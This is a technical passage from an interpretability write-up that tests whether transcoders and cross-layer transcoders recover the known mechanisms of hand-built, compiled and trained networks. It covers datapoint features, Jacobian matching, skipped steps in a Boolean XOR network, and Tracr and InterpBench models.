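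Olah describes the amount of memorisation as marginal when the repeated input makes up 5% of the data, and no ordinary passage takes up that much of a language model's training text. Exact repeats do occur on a smaller scale. If a model reads text in stretches of 128 tokens that all open with the same marker, there are no earlier tokens for the marker to attend to, so each MLP layer always receives the same vector there. That vector makes up 0.8% of the transcoder's data unless the researcher leaves it out. Whether 0.8% is enough for memorisation depends on the penalty and on how much the shortcut disturbs other inputs, which one planted point in a small network can't show.

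The result weakens the reassuring argument about sorting programs that must agree on the contents of memory after every operation. This transcoder had only one layer to match and could have copied it exactly, but still used a different mechanism.

### What the derivatives reveal

On $p$ the outputs agree, so only a change to the input can expose the datapoint feature. If $x_1$ drops from 1 to 0.9, the original layer's output becomes (0.9, 1, 1). The datapoint feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). In the original each output depends on its own coordinate, and in the transcoder each depends equally on all three. For the first three coordinates, the Jacobians at $p$ are

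$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{J} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their alignment, the cosine similarity between the two tables of numbers, is $3/(\sqrt{3}\cdot 3) \approx 0.58$.

A more selective datapoint feature is worse in this respect, because it has to be steeper to respond to a narrower range of inputs. With $\lambda = 2$ and $b = 5$, the feature still gives the right answer on $p$, because 6 − 5 = 1, but it outputs 0 on (1, 1, 0.5) and disturbs fewer ordinary inputs. Every entry of its Jacobian is 2. The cosine with the true Jacobian stays at 0.58 because it ignores scale, while the sum of squared differences rises from 6 to 27.

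This suggested a remedy to Olah, which is to add the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

The subscript $F$ means that we sum the squares of all the entries. Computing the whole Jacobian for every training input would be far too slow. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, keeps a vector of 2,560 numbers for each token, so one layer's Jacobian has about 6.5 million entries per token. Olah's shortcut is to pick a random vector $v$ and compare only $J_{\text{MLP}}v$ with $J_{\text{TC}}v$, which standard training software can compute quickly. On average, this gives the same penalty, up to a constant.

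The 3-by-3 example confirms it. Let each entry of $v$ be 1 or −1 at random, and let $M = J - \hat{J}$, which has zeros on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. If all three entries of $v$ have the same sign, the squared length of $Mv$ is 12. If one sign differs from the other two, the squared length is 4. The second case is three times as likely, so the average is (12 + 3 × 4)/4 = 6, which is the sum of the squared entries of $M$.

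Matching derivatives is an older idea from knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to imitate a larger teacher. *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks* (2023) explains that the usual loss matches the two networks' outputs on the training samples but not their gradients, so the networks may behave differently on other inputs. An earlier method, Sobolev training, used random vectors to avoid comparing full Jacobians, though according to the paper even this takes a lot of computation for language tasks with large vocabularies. Olah's version is a much smaller job because it deals with one layer at a time.

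*Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) shows that Jacobian matching can be interpreted as adding noise to the inputs. In Olah's network, this would mean replacing each copy of $p$ with a slightly different point, such as (0.9, 1, 1), and training on the layer's true output there. The copies would then no longer be identical, and the datapoint feature would make errors on almost all of them.

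With the Jacobian term in the loss, the datapoint feature disappeared. Olah writes that this basically fixed the problem, but the features for the three coordinates used in $p$ were still somewhat rotated, which left a residual in the comparison with the library of circuits. The memorisation score would not detect this rotation, since a rotated feature that writes to a single coordinate scores zero. A researcher who had only that score might have concluded that the transcoder had recovered the true units exactly.

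### Two ways for the remedy to go wrong

A transcoder might satisfy the Jacobian term while still using the shortcut. One of its features can have large weights and a very negative offset, so that it is barely active but has a large derivative. Researchers who study adversarial attacks (small input changes that make a network fail) call a similar problem gradient masking, where training produces misleading gradients but leaves the network's behaviour much the same.

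A feature could compute $\text{ReLU}(10x_1 - 9.9)$ and write 0.1 times the result to the first output. At $x_1 = 1$, its activation is 0.1 and it adds only 0.01 to the output, but the derivative of that contribution with respect to $x_1$ is 10 × 0.1 = 1, as large as a true unit's. Several features like this could supply the derivatives needed to satisfy the loss while the datapoint feature still produced the output.

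The L1 penalty on the barely active feature is only 0.01. The tanh penalty with its constant at 4 is about 0.04, and a strict count of active features would give 1. Olah found that the tanh form helps significantly, though by this calculation it still penalises the feature much less than a strict count would. Olah also proposes penalising each active feature by the length of its encoder vector times the length of its decoder vector. The penalty on the barely active feature would then be 10 × 0.1 = 1, the same as for a true unit, so it would have no advantage.

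Superposition leaves traces in a layer's Jacobian, so matching that Jacobian perfectly may be the wrong goal. Olah expects a feature spread over ten neurons to have one strong direction of response and nine weak ones left over from other features.

A companion note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), gives some idea of what these leftovers look like. It describes small networks that had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. The connections between features were a mixture of useful weights and interference, which either had no effect on the network's accuracy or reduced it. A second network trained from a different random start had the same useful connections, but its interference was unrelated to the first network's. In a more elaborate version, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so deleting the small weights would not have separated them.

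A transcoder that matched such a layer's Jacobian perfectly would have to copy the interference too. The absolute-value layer has no interference, so it is the most favourable case for Jacobian matching, and success there doesn't show how strongly to apply the method elsewhere. Interference also makes Jacobian alignment hard to interpret as a score. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an alignment of about 0.3 for a transcoder in Gemma 3 4B, and nobody knows how much of the shortfall is interference that the transcoder correctly left out.

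### When a datapoint feature is correct

Olah's datapoint feature is a mistake only because the original layer has nothing like it. But language models do memorise some text. Lange and colleagues, for example, studied how Gemma 2 2B reproduces a passage of the MIT software licence word for word. A transcoder for such a model should have features for what the model has memorised, so finding a datapoint feature isn't by itself evidence of an error.

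A network needs little repetition to memorise a point. Henighan and colleagues trained tiny networks to store inputs with 10,000 coordinates in two dimensions. Networks trained on few examples arranged the examples themselves in a regular polygon, while those trained on many stored five general features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other features. Adam Jermyn, an outside researcher who replicated the work, then trained a network on 30,000 examples in which one point appeared five times. The repeated point took one of the five places, next to four general features, so a transcoder feature for that point would have been correct in this network.

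Large models pose a problem because the same passages tend to be repeated in both their training data and the transcoder's. Copies of a licence in the model's data may lead the model to memorise it, and copies in the transcoder's data may lead the transcoder to memorise it whether or not the model has.

In principle the Jacobian can separate these cases. If the original layer also used a datapoint feature to produce its output at $p$, lowering $x_1$ to 0.9 would change all three of its outputs, its Jacobian at $p$ would be all ones, and the transcoder's feature would match it. Jacobian matching should then leave the feature in place. But Olah tested only an original that doesn't memorise, so this half of the argument is untested.

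Superposition could make the distinction harder to draw. Henighan and colleagues reason that a language model would waste neurons if it gave each memorised passage its own neuron. Two passages never occur at the same place in a text, so they can share neurons without interfering. The layer's derivatives at one memorised passage would then partly reflect other passages, and a transcoder with a correct feature for that passage could still have low Jacobian alignment there.

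## A hand-built two-layer network: a Boolean function and a skipped step

Absolute value takes only one step, so Olah's network can't be used to test whether a transcoder preserves a sequence of steps. That test needs a network with at least two layers, where the second uses what the first computed. Lange and colleagues set the weights of such a network by hand for *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which began as a one-week research sprint and later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. They trained a PLT and a CLT on the network. The PLT recovered the two steps, but the CLT computed the answer directly from the input.

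### The network's two steps

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each of its four inputs is 1 for true or −1 for false, which gives 16 possible combinations. The answer is true for the four combinations in which a differs from b and c differs from d.

Lange and colleagues number the layers from 0. Layer 0 has four neurons, two for each XOR:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

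Layer 1 has a single neuron, which reads these four:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the answer is true. Since $a-b=2$, $e=1$ and $f=\text{ReLU}(-3)=0$. Likewise, $g=1$ and $h=0$. The neuron in layer 1 receives 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1, so $i=1$.

If d is 1 instead, the input is (1, −1, 1, 1) and the second XOR is false. The value of $e$ is still 1, but $c-d=0$, so $g$ and $h$ are both $\text{ReLU}(-1)=0$. Layer 1 receives 1 − 1 = 0, so $i=0$, and $i$ is positive only when both XORs are true.

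The network has no attention layers. Each of the nine values from a to i has its own coordinate in the residual stream. The inputs a to d are still in the residual stream when layer 1 runs, but the neuron in that layer does not use them.

### What the PLT and the CLT learned

Lange and colleagues ran all 16 inputs through the network, recorded each MLP layer's inputs and outputs, and trained JumpReLU transcoders with 32 features per layer until they converged. They standardised the recorded values so that errors at the two layers would count equally.

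Both transcoders reproduced the outputs perfectly. Like the real neuron, the PLT's layer-1 features read only e, f, g and h (their other encoder weights were zero) and were active only when the answer was true. The loss didn't force this result, because the features could also have read a to d directly, and four such features, one for each true input, would have been just as sparse.

The CLT had no active features in layer 1 on any input and produced $i$ entirely from layer-0 features that wrote to layer 1's output. Of its 32 layer-0 features, 24 were never active, and the remaining eight worked as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four true inputs and set all the intermediate and final values directly. Each of the other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. A true input had one active feature, and a false input had two or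 three, for an average of about two.

The CLT computed $e$ through $h$ correctly, so someone who looked only at its reconstructions would see every intermediate value. But the CLT skips a step, because these values have no influence on $i$. An attribution graph would show edges leading from the inputs to $e$ through $h$ and others leading from the inputs to $i$, but none from the intermediate values to $i$.

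### One feature in two layers, or two steps?

A CLT is supposed to merge layers in some cases. The idea comes from *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a research note on crosscoders, the family of sparse networks that includes CLTs. Two successive layers are almost like parallel branches, except that the second can also read what the first wrote. A model with more layers than a computation needs may do part of it in one layer and part in the next. For example, layers 0 and 1 might each read $x$ and add $\tfrac12\text{ReLU}(x)$ in the same direction. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition, and a single CLT feature that writes to both layers describes it well.

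In the Boolean network, by contrast, layer 1 depends on layer 0's results. The clearest way to tell the two cases apart is to ablate what layer 0 passes to layer 1. In the $\text{ReLU}(x)$ example, layer 1 still adds its half, because it reads $x$ itself. In the Boolean network, setting e through h to zero on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) changes $i$ from 1 to $\text{ReLU}(-1)=0$. In the CLT, $i$ stays at 1, because the CLT's features read only a through d.

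Here the ablation can leave the network in a state that a real input produces. Removing $g$ alone leaves $e=1$ and $f=g=h=0$, the values that the input (1, −1, 1, 1) produces. Layer 1 then outputs 0, as it does for that input, while the CLT still gives 1.

Lange and colleagues also suggest a simpler check. They argue that if one layer writes in a direction largely orthogonal to what the next layer writes, the first layer must have computed a separate intermediate. This inference is safe in a network whose designer gave each value its own coordinate, but it seems less safe in a language model. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model, the decoder directions of most features drifted substantially between layers, even where the features remained strong, and one feature that persisted throughout the model changed direction rapidly. Two orthogonal directions might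 therefore be the same feature at different depths.

A skipped step also affects experiments that use the CLT to steer the original network. Suppose a CLT feature for (1, −1, 1, −1) writes $e=1$ and $g=1$ at layer 0 and $i=1$ at layer 1. A researcher adds these values to the original network while it processes (1, 1, 1, 1), where $e$ through $i$ are all zero. Layer 1 computes $i=1$ from the added $e$ and $g$, and the researcher's addition at layer 1 raises $i$ to 2.

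To avoid this double counting, Ameisen and colleagues compute the changed MLP outputs in advance and hold the layers at those values up to a chosen depth, after which the original model runs normally. In the Boolean network, the chosen depth determines whether the intervention tests the original's second step. Holding both layers gives $i=1$ only because the researcher has set it to 1. Holding only layer 0 also gives $i=1$, but layer 1 has computed it from $e$ and $g$. The final value is correct in both cases, so checking it can't show that the CLT has left out the second step.

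### Why the loss favours the shortcut

Lange and colleagues argue that the CLT skips the step because of how its training measures sparsity. A wide shallow network can often approximate a deep one, and a CLT's early features amount to a very wide shallow network with outputs at every depth. The shallow version probably needs many more units, but the loss penalises features only when they are active, and writing to further layers adds very little to an active feature's penalty.

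This is because the standard penalty uses the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, its concatenated vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, whereas $N$ separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of $N$. For ten layers, these lengths are about 3.2 and 10.

The table shows this for the true input (1, −1, 1, −1) and compares three ways to write $e=1$, $g=1$ and $i=1$. All activations are 1, and the example ignores standardisation. The last column uses a tanh penalty with the constant at 4, as in Olah's test.

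| Features used | Active features | Length of joined vectors | Sum of lengths at each layer | tanh penalty, either length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One each for $e$, $g$ and $i$, like the real neurons | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| One for $e$ and $g$ together, one at layer 1 for $i$ | 2 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| One at layer 0 for all three | 1 | 1.73 | 2.41 | 1.00 |

The middle row shows that part of the saving comes from merging $e$ and $g$ within layer 0, which a PLT could do too. The rest comes from skipping layer 1.

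Researchers already knew about this difference between the two ways of measuring length. Lindsey and colleagues summed the lengths layer by layer in their crosscoder experiments. They noted that a joint length gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active features, and might be preferable where layer-specific features don't matter. According to a later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread about comparing two models with a shared crosscoder, summing the lengths produces features that belong mainly to one model, while a joint length does not. Layer-specific features matter in circuit tracing because they may be the intermediate steps.

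Lange and colleagues find going back to summing the most promising remedy. With a linear penalty, this would remove the advantage of skipping layer 1 but would not favour the true mechanism, since the last two rows of the table would then tie at 2.41. With a tanh penalty, the change may have no effect, because the tanh is almost flat at these activations and the penalty on a single feature is about 1 whichever way its length is measured.

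That may be why summed lengths made little difference in an early attempt to use them in the penalty. Hansen, who trained CLTs for the Qwen 3 models, found that active features were spread over the layers in much the same way as before. The decoder vectors did vary more in length, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh. Hansen experimented with this only a little, and the tanh explanation is untested.

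TopK CLTs have no such penalty. In the version by Zhuo and colleagues, whether a feature is selected depends on its activation times the length of its concatenated decoder vectors, so writing to more layers, if anything, makes a feature more likely to be active.

### Sixteen inputs and 32 features

The most obvious objection to the experiment is that it is small enough for a lookup table, with 32 features per layer and only 16 inputs. Each input can have its own feature, whose encoder vector is that input's signs. The dot product of this vector is 4 with that input and at most 2 with any other, so a threshold of 3 makes the feature active on that input alone. Its decoder vectors can then be set to produce any output. Such a table could fit random numbers at both layers as easily as it fits a Boolean function.

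The Boolean CLT had four features for every input, whereas the language-model CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained had about 1.2 million features for 3.2 billion training tokens, or roughly 2,700 tokens per feature. Lookup tables also grow quickly as XORs are added. If the function required ten XORs to be true, the original design would need 21 neurons, while a table with one feature for each true input would need $2^{10}=1{,}024$ features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger settings, where a CLT might have to learn the intermediate steps. However, a CLT for a language model only has to cover combinations that are common in its training data.

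A smaller dictionary would help separate the two explanations, spare capacity and the penalty. Four features at layer 0 couldn't produce all five outputs, e to i, because the outputs are linearly independent even after allowing for constant terms. An exact fit would have to use layer 1. Retraining the CLT with five, six or more features at layer 0 would show how much spare capacity it takes for the second step to disappear.

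### The cost of writing "off"

Standardising the data may have influenced the result too. Each of the five neurons is on for four of the 16 inputs, so its mean output is 0.25 and its standard deviation is about 0.43. After the usual standardisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, "on" becomes 1.73 and "off" becomes −0.58, so a value of zero no longer means off.

This is harmless if the transcoder's output includes a constant term (a bias), because the constant supplies −0.58 everywhere and features only need to be active when a neuron is on. Without a constant, some feature has to be active on every input to produce the off values. Ameisen and colleagues' equations for CLTs contain no constants, and Zhuo and colleagues explicitly follow them in leaving constants out. Anthropic's training recipe for sparse autoencoders and crosscoders, in the Transformer Circuits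 Thread, has constants in both the encoder and the decoder.

With constants, the CLT's solution is less sparse than copying the five neurons. Each neuron is on for a quarter of the inputs, so copying them takes an average of 1.25 active features per input, while the CLT's solution takes about two. A sparser lookup table, with one feature for each of the 12 inputs that have at least one true XOR, would lower the average to 0.75, but the trained CLT didn't learn it. The number of active features therefore doesn't explain why the CLT learned the solution it did.

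Without constants, separate features for the two XORs would require at least three active features, one for each XOR and another at layer 1, so the CLT's average of two is a real saving. Skipping layer 1 saves one active feature on every input, compared with an average of a quarter of a feature if constants are free.

The reported results give conflicting evidence about whether the transcoders use constants. The PLT's layer-1 features are inactive on all 12 false inputs, yet the reconstruction is perfect, so either a constant supplies the off value or the standardisation left that value at zero. The CLT, however, has more active features on false inputs than on true ones, and four of its eight features cancel values, so it seems to need features to produce the off value. Training the CLT with and without constants would settle the question and take very little computing.

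The experiment gives stronger evidence that a CLT can skip a step than about why this one did. But the argument about the penalty doesn't depend on this run, since it follows from the formula for any CLT whose penalty uses a joined decoder length. Lange and colleagues also looked for the penalty's effects in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, where the true steps are unknown.

### Could a one-layer copy be faithful?

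One reader of the online version objected that a single layer could do everything in this task, so a faithful one-layer CLT should be possible. Lange replied that no such CLT can be faithful, because the real circuit has two separate steps. A one-layer CLT could reconstruct the outputs perfectly "always and everywhere", Lange wrote, but the purpose of a CLT is to show how the original network solved the task.

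Perfect reconstruction everywhere is impossible, though, if "everywhere" includes inputs other than 1 and −1. To see this, write $u=a-b$ and $v=c-d$. If $v$ is between −1 and 1, then $g$ and $h$ are both zero, and the network's answer simplifies to

$$i = \text{ReLU}(|u|-2)$$

As $u$ rises past 2, $i$ begins to grow, so the function has a kink there. But if $v$ is 2, $g$ is already 1 and $i$ starts growing at $u=1$, so the slope is constant around $u=2$ and there is no kink. The kink at $u=2$ therefore exists only for $v$ between −1 and 1.

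A finite network with one hidden ReLU layer can't have a kink that stops partway. Each of its neurons switches on along a flat, infinite boundary, and the change in slope is the same everywhere along it. If several neurons share a boundary and cancel out, they cancel along its entire length. The same holds for JumpReLU features, which add a jump of constant height at the boundary. So a one-layer copy can match all 16 training inputs but not the original function on all real-valued inputs.

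This is a familiar limit of shallow networks. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (2026) gives two as the best proven lower bound on the number of hidden layers needed to represent piecewise linear functions exactly.

An input such as (0.5, −1, 1, −1) might reveal a difference. It gives $e=\text{ReLU}(1.5-1)=0.5$ and $g=1$, so the original gives $i=0.5$. A lookup feature might compute $a-b+c-d$, which is 4 on the true input (1, −1, 1, −1), and write a quarter of that to $i$. On the new input the sum is 3.5, so the feature would write 0.875 if its threshold was below 3.5 and 0 otherwise. Neither matches the correct value of 0.5.

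A better shortcut passes this test. Take four features at layer 0 that compute

$$\text{ReLU}(u+v-3), \quad \text{ReLU}(u-v-3), \quad \text{ReLU}(-u+v-3), \quad \text{ReLU}(-u-v-3)$$

and let each write its activation to $i$. On (0.5, −1, 1, −1), the first gives 1.5 + 2 − 3 = 0.5, which is correct. In fact, the sum of the four equals $i$ whenever all four inputs lie between −1 and 1. In that range, $u$ and $v$ form a square from −2 to 2, and $i$ is zero except in the square's four corners. A single straight line cuts off each corner, so one feature per corner is enough. The kinks that a one-layer network can't copy lie on the edge of the square or outside it.

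The four shortcut features and four features that copy e to h form a CLT with eight features, all at layer 0. This CLT matches both layers of the original for inputs between −1 and 1, but it still skips the second step. Testing non-binary inputs in that range or comparing derivatives inside it would never reveal the skipped step, since the two functions are identical there. Larger inputs do reveal it. On (2, −1, 0, 0), the original has $e=2$ and gives $i=1$, but $u=3$ and $v=0$, so all four shortcut features give zero.

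This gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Any one-layer copy must make wrong predictions on some unfamiliar inputs. But those inputs may all lie outside the range that anyone thinks to test, whereas ablating the handoff reveals the missing step on an ordinary input. The write-up of the Boolean experiment includes no test of the trained CLT on non-binary inputs, so we don't know how far its lookup table departs from the original there.

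### Proposed remedies

Besides summing the decoder lengths, Lange and colleagues propose penalising large differences in L0 between layers, letting each feature write only to the next few layers, and rewarding features whose activations follow those of real neurons. They had tested none of these systematically. Penalising differences in L0 could force features into layers that do very little. Limiting how far features can write still allows shortcuts within that distance. In a two-layer network, any limit that lets a feature write to the next layer would allow the skipped step.

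## Transformers compiled from a program, or trained to follow one

The absolute-value and Boolean networks have no attention layers, and someone had to choose every weight by hand. A compiler removes both limits by turning a short program, written by the researcher, into the weights of a working transformer. The program then serves as the known algorithm. But compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so researchers have also trained networks to follow a given program and searched for programs in networks trained in the ordinary way.

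### From program to weights

The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each token. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP layer does. Attention corresponds to two operations. *Select* determines which tokens each token takes information from, and *aggregate* averages a variable over those tokens.

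Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler for RASP. Their main example computes, at every token, what share of the tokens so far (including the current one) are "x". For the input x, a, c, x it works as follows:

| Line of the program | Part of the transformer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | First MLP layer | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Attention pattern of a head in the second attention layer | Each token attends to itself and all earlier ones |
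| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | Output of the same head | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

Tracr first works out which operations depend on which. It also lists every value each variable might take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. It then translates each operation into a block of ready-made weights, assigns the blocks to layers and joins them into one network.

Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. A numerical variable takes one dimension, and a categorical variable takes one per possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the rest. The example's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

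The MLP step needs only one neuron, which computes $\text{ReLU}(t)$, where $t$ is the dimension for the token "x", and writes the result to `is_x`. The attention head gives selected tokens a higher score than the others and multiplies all scores by 100. Softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to 1, then gives the selected tokens almost exactly equal weights and the others almost none. At the third token the weights are 1/3 each, and the average of 1, 0 and 0 is 1/3.

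The first attention layer and the second MLP layer do nothing. They exist because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that Tracr's rules for assigning operations to layers often produce more layers than the program needs.

A second program sorts numbers. For each number, the first attention layer and MLP layer count how many numbers in the input are no larger than it, which gives its target position. For the input 3, 1, 2, the target positions are also 3, 1 and 2. The second attention layer uses these positions to determine where to attend, and moves each number into place.

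### Squeezing the residual stream

Compiled models have no superposition because each variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues add some by compressing the residual stream from $D$ dimensions to a smaller number $d$. They train a single $D \times d$ matrix $W$ and freeze all other weights. Every layer writes to the compressed stream through $W$ and reads from it through $W^\top$. The loss is the error in the final output plus the squared differences between each layer's output in the compressed model and in the original.

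The counting model worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. With eight, the token "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept separate dimensions, while the other tokens, which the program doesn't need, disappeared. The dimensions for positions overlapped, but they rarely interfere because each token has only one position.

The compressed sorting model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8. The compiled model stored each target position as a category, while the compressed one seemed to store it as a single number. The original program therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though the training loss had compared the two models at every layer. A researcher who judged a transcoder for the compressed model against that program might blame the transcoder for a change caused by compression.

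It is also unclear how much superposition results from compressing a model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated the effective number of features in compressed models and in transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks. Both kinds settled at 12 features for reversing a sequence and 10 for sorting one, although the compiled reversal model had 45 dimensions. Under further compression, the number of features fell with the number of dimensions until performance collapsed. The models never represented more features than they had dimensions. This fits the theory that only sparse features can share dimensions with little interference, because an algorithm tends to need most of its variables on every input.

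Compressed models are also a limited test of transcoders. Because the layer weights are frozen, each neuron keeps the one function the compiler gave it, and only the directions it reads and writes overlap. A transcoder could simply copy the neurons, so these models don't test the harder case in which several features share the same neurons.

### Training a network to follow the program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, object that most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, and that linear compression leaves the all-zero components in place. Compiled models may also be too easy a test. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) tried a method based on sparse autoencoders on four Tracr programs, including the counting program. For all four, the method ranked every attention component that the program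 used above every one that it didn't.

InterpBench instead contains transformers trained by gradient descent to follow known programs. It builds on interchange intervention training, which turns the swap test for causal abstraction into a training goal. The researcher first assigns each part of the compiled network to an attention head or MLP layer in the new one. During training, both networks run on a base input, with one part's activations replaced by those from a source input. The loss penalizes differences between the two networks' outputs.

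In the counting program, suppose the base is a, a, a, a and the source is x, x, a, a. Taking `is_x` from the source changes the program's output from all zeros to 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2. The new network must give the same output when its chosen MLP layer's activations come from the source.

This leaves the unassigned parts of the network free to help with the task. In Gupta and colleagues' example, a network should compute $3x+2$ in one place but does part of the computation elsewhere, and still passes every swap. Their strict version also swaps activations in unassigned parts and penalises any departure from the base input's correct output. A third term in the loss rewards correct answers when nothing is swapped. Training on the 16 main tasks continued until the network passed every swap of both kinds on held-out data.

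Parts outside the intended circuit still affected the output without the strictness term, but had little effect with it. This was also true when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their average values, but not when they used zeros. They acknowledge that the intended circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

They checked in two ways how close these networks are to natural ones, meaning networks trained only to give the right answers. For the counting task, the strictly trained and natural networks had very similar distributions of output weights in the first MLP layer, while the compiled network's distribution differed. They also ran ACDC, a method that searches for a circuit by discarding connections that make little difference, on 11 tasks. After they removed the parts that ACDC had rejected at various thresholds,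 the strictly trained networks' accuracy was closer than the compiled networks' to that of the natural networks. Both results support using the strictly trained networks to test circuit-finding methods, but neither shows that an MLP layer in them computes its function as a naturally trained layer would, which matters more for transcoders.

The training procedure doesn't work reliably on new programs. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) needed more examples to train a neural network to find circuits, so they applied strict interchange intervention training to 30 programs from *TracrBench*, a collection of RASP programs generated with language models. They then reloaded each trained network and checked whether it reproduced its program's behaviour on held-out inputs. Twenty-one programs failed, one didn't compile within the time limit, and eight were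 added to the benchmark.

Tan and colleagues also set aside 48 of the 84 InterpBench networks derived from RASP programs, because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. These networks may not be duplicates for a transcoder test. A circuit in this sense is a list of connections between attention heads and MLP layers, so two programs can have the same circuit but different functions inside the MLP layers.

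### Looking for a program in an ordinarily trained network

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, worked in the other direction. They trained a two-layer transformer to add 1 to a binary number, with no term in the loss to favour any algorithm, and then checked whether it had learned the one that a program prescribes. The program is in B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. For each output digit it has three steps:

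1. Copy the corresponding input digit.
2. Compute the carry, which is 1 if all the digits to the right are 1.
3. Take the XOR of the digit and the carry.

For 1011, the carries from left to right are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the last three digits flip and the answer is 1100.

At each layer, Lu and colleagues trained a method to find a single direction that carried a given step's result. They then swapped the activations along that direction between two inputs and checked whether the output changed as the program predicts. For 16-digit numbers, the best directions gave the predicted output in 98% of swaps for the copied digit, 96% for the carry and 97% for the XOR, where chance is 50%. These directions were in the first attention layer, the first MLP layer and the second MLP layer, as the program implies. When the researchers replaced XOR in the program with an incorrect operation, AND or OR, agreement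 for the last step fell to 52–54%.

Lu and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders with 1,024 features at these three places. For each step, one feature had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the step's value, and its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.91 with the direction found by swapping. This is good evidence that unsupervised features can match the steps of a known program, but Lu and colleagues use it only as a cross-check and take their causal evidence from the swaps. Causal tests matter in this network because simple classifiers could read each step's value from the activations with at least 97% accuracy, yet swaps along the classifiers' directions agreed with the program only 68–82% of the time. Lu and colleagues also report only the best-matching feature for each step, so the same step may also have been split among other features.

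In the second MLP layer, an autoencoder needs only one feature to represent the finished XOR, but a transcoder has to compute it. If it does so from the digit and the carry, it needs two ReLU features, just as the Boolean network needs two neurons for each XOR. Two features for this step would therefore be correct, and a researcher shouldn't count them as a split unit. The program also doesn't fully describe the transformer. An MLP layer processes each token position separately, so attention must bring in the digits to the right before the first MLP layer can compute the carry, and none of the program's three steps covers this.

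### A transcoder test on the counting program

There appears to be no published test of a PLT or CLT on a compiled or strictly trained transformer. The closest is a test in *Sparse Transformer* on a language model with known units. But the counting program is simple enough to work out what to look for in such a test.

The program's second MLP layer does nothing, so a CLT has no later step to skip, and the program needs one more line. Suppose we add `majority = frac_prevs > 1/2`, which the second MLP layer computes. Each input has four tokens from the vocabulary x, a, b, c.

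A correct transcoder has one feature in the first MLP layer, with an encoder that reads only $t$ and a decoder that writes only to `is_x`. In the second MLP layer, its features read only `frac_prevs` and write only to `majority`. The number of these second-layer features could reasonably differ from the number of neurons. If $f$ is `frac_prevs`, two ReLU neurons can produce the jump between 1/2 and the next possible value, 2/3, as $6\,\text{ReLU}(f-\tfrac12) - 6\,\text{ReLU}(f-\tfrac23)$. A single JumpReLU feature can come very close to the same jump. A transcoder with this single feature would score lower on a metric based on matching neurons, even though the feature computes the right step from the right quantity.

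A CLT could **skip a step** at the first token. If that token is "x", the share is 1 and `majority` is true. A CLT feature for "x in first position" could write both `is_x` and `majority`, and the feature in the second MLP layer could stay off at that token. This takes one active feature instead of two. A researcher can detect the skipped step by setting `is_x` to zero before the second attention layer reads it. In the original transformer, `majority` then falls to 0 at the first token, but in the CLT it stays at 1.

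The shortcut can't spread to later tokens, because the answer there depends on earlier tokens. At the third token, for example, an "x" may bring the share to 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The features in the first MLP layer receive only the current token and its position, since the first attention layer does nothing. A CLT can therefore skip much less in this program than in the Boolean network, where all the inputs were in one vector. If attention also limits skipping in larger models, the Boolean result may overstate the danger there, at least for steps that combine information from several tokens.

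**A split unit** would be harder to prevent. Let $s_k$ be 1 at position $k$ and 0 elsewhere. The four features

$$\text{ReLU}(t + s_k - 1), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

each recognise "x" at one position and write 1 to `is_x`. Exactly one of them is active whenever the token is "x", so the reconstruction error, L0 and the sparsity penalty are all the same as for the single correct feature. The loss gives no reason to prefer either version. The difference appears in the derivatives: the original's output depends only on $t$, and the transcoder's depends equally on $t$ and $s_k$, so their Jacobian alignment at such a token is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

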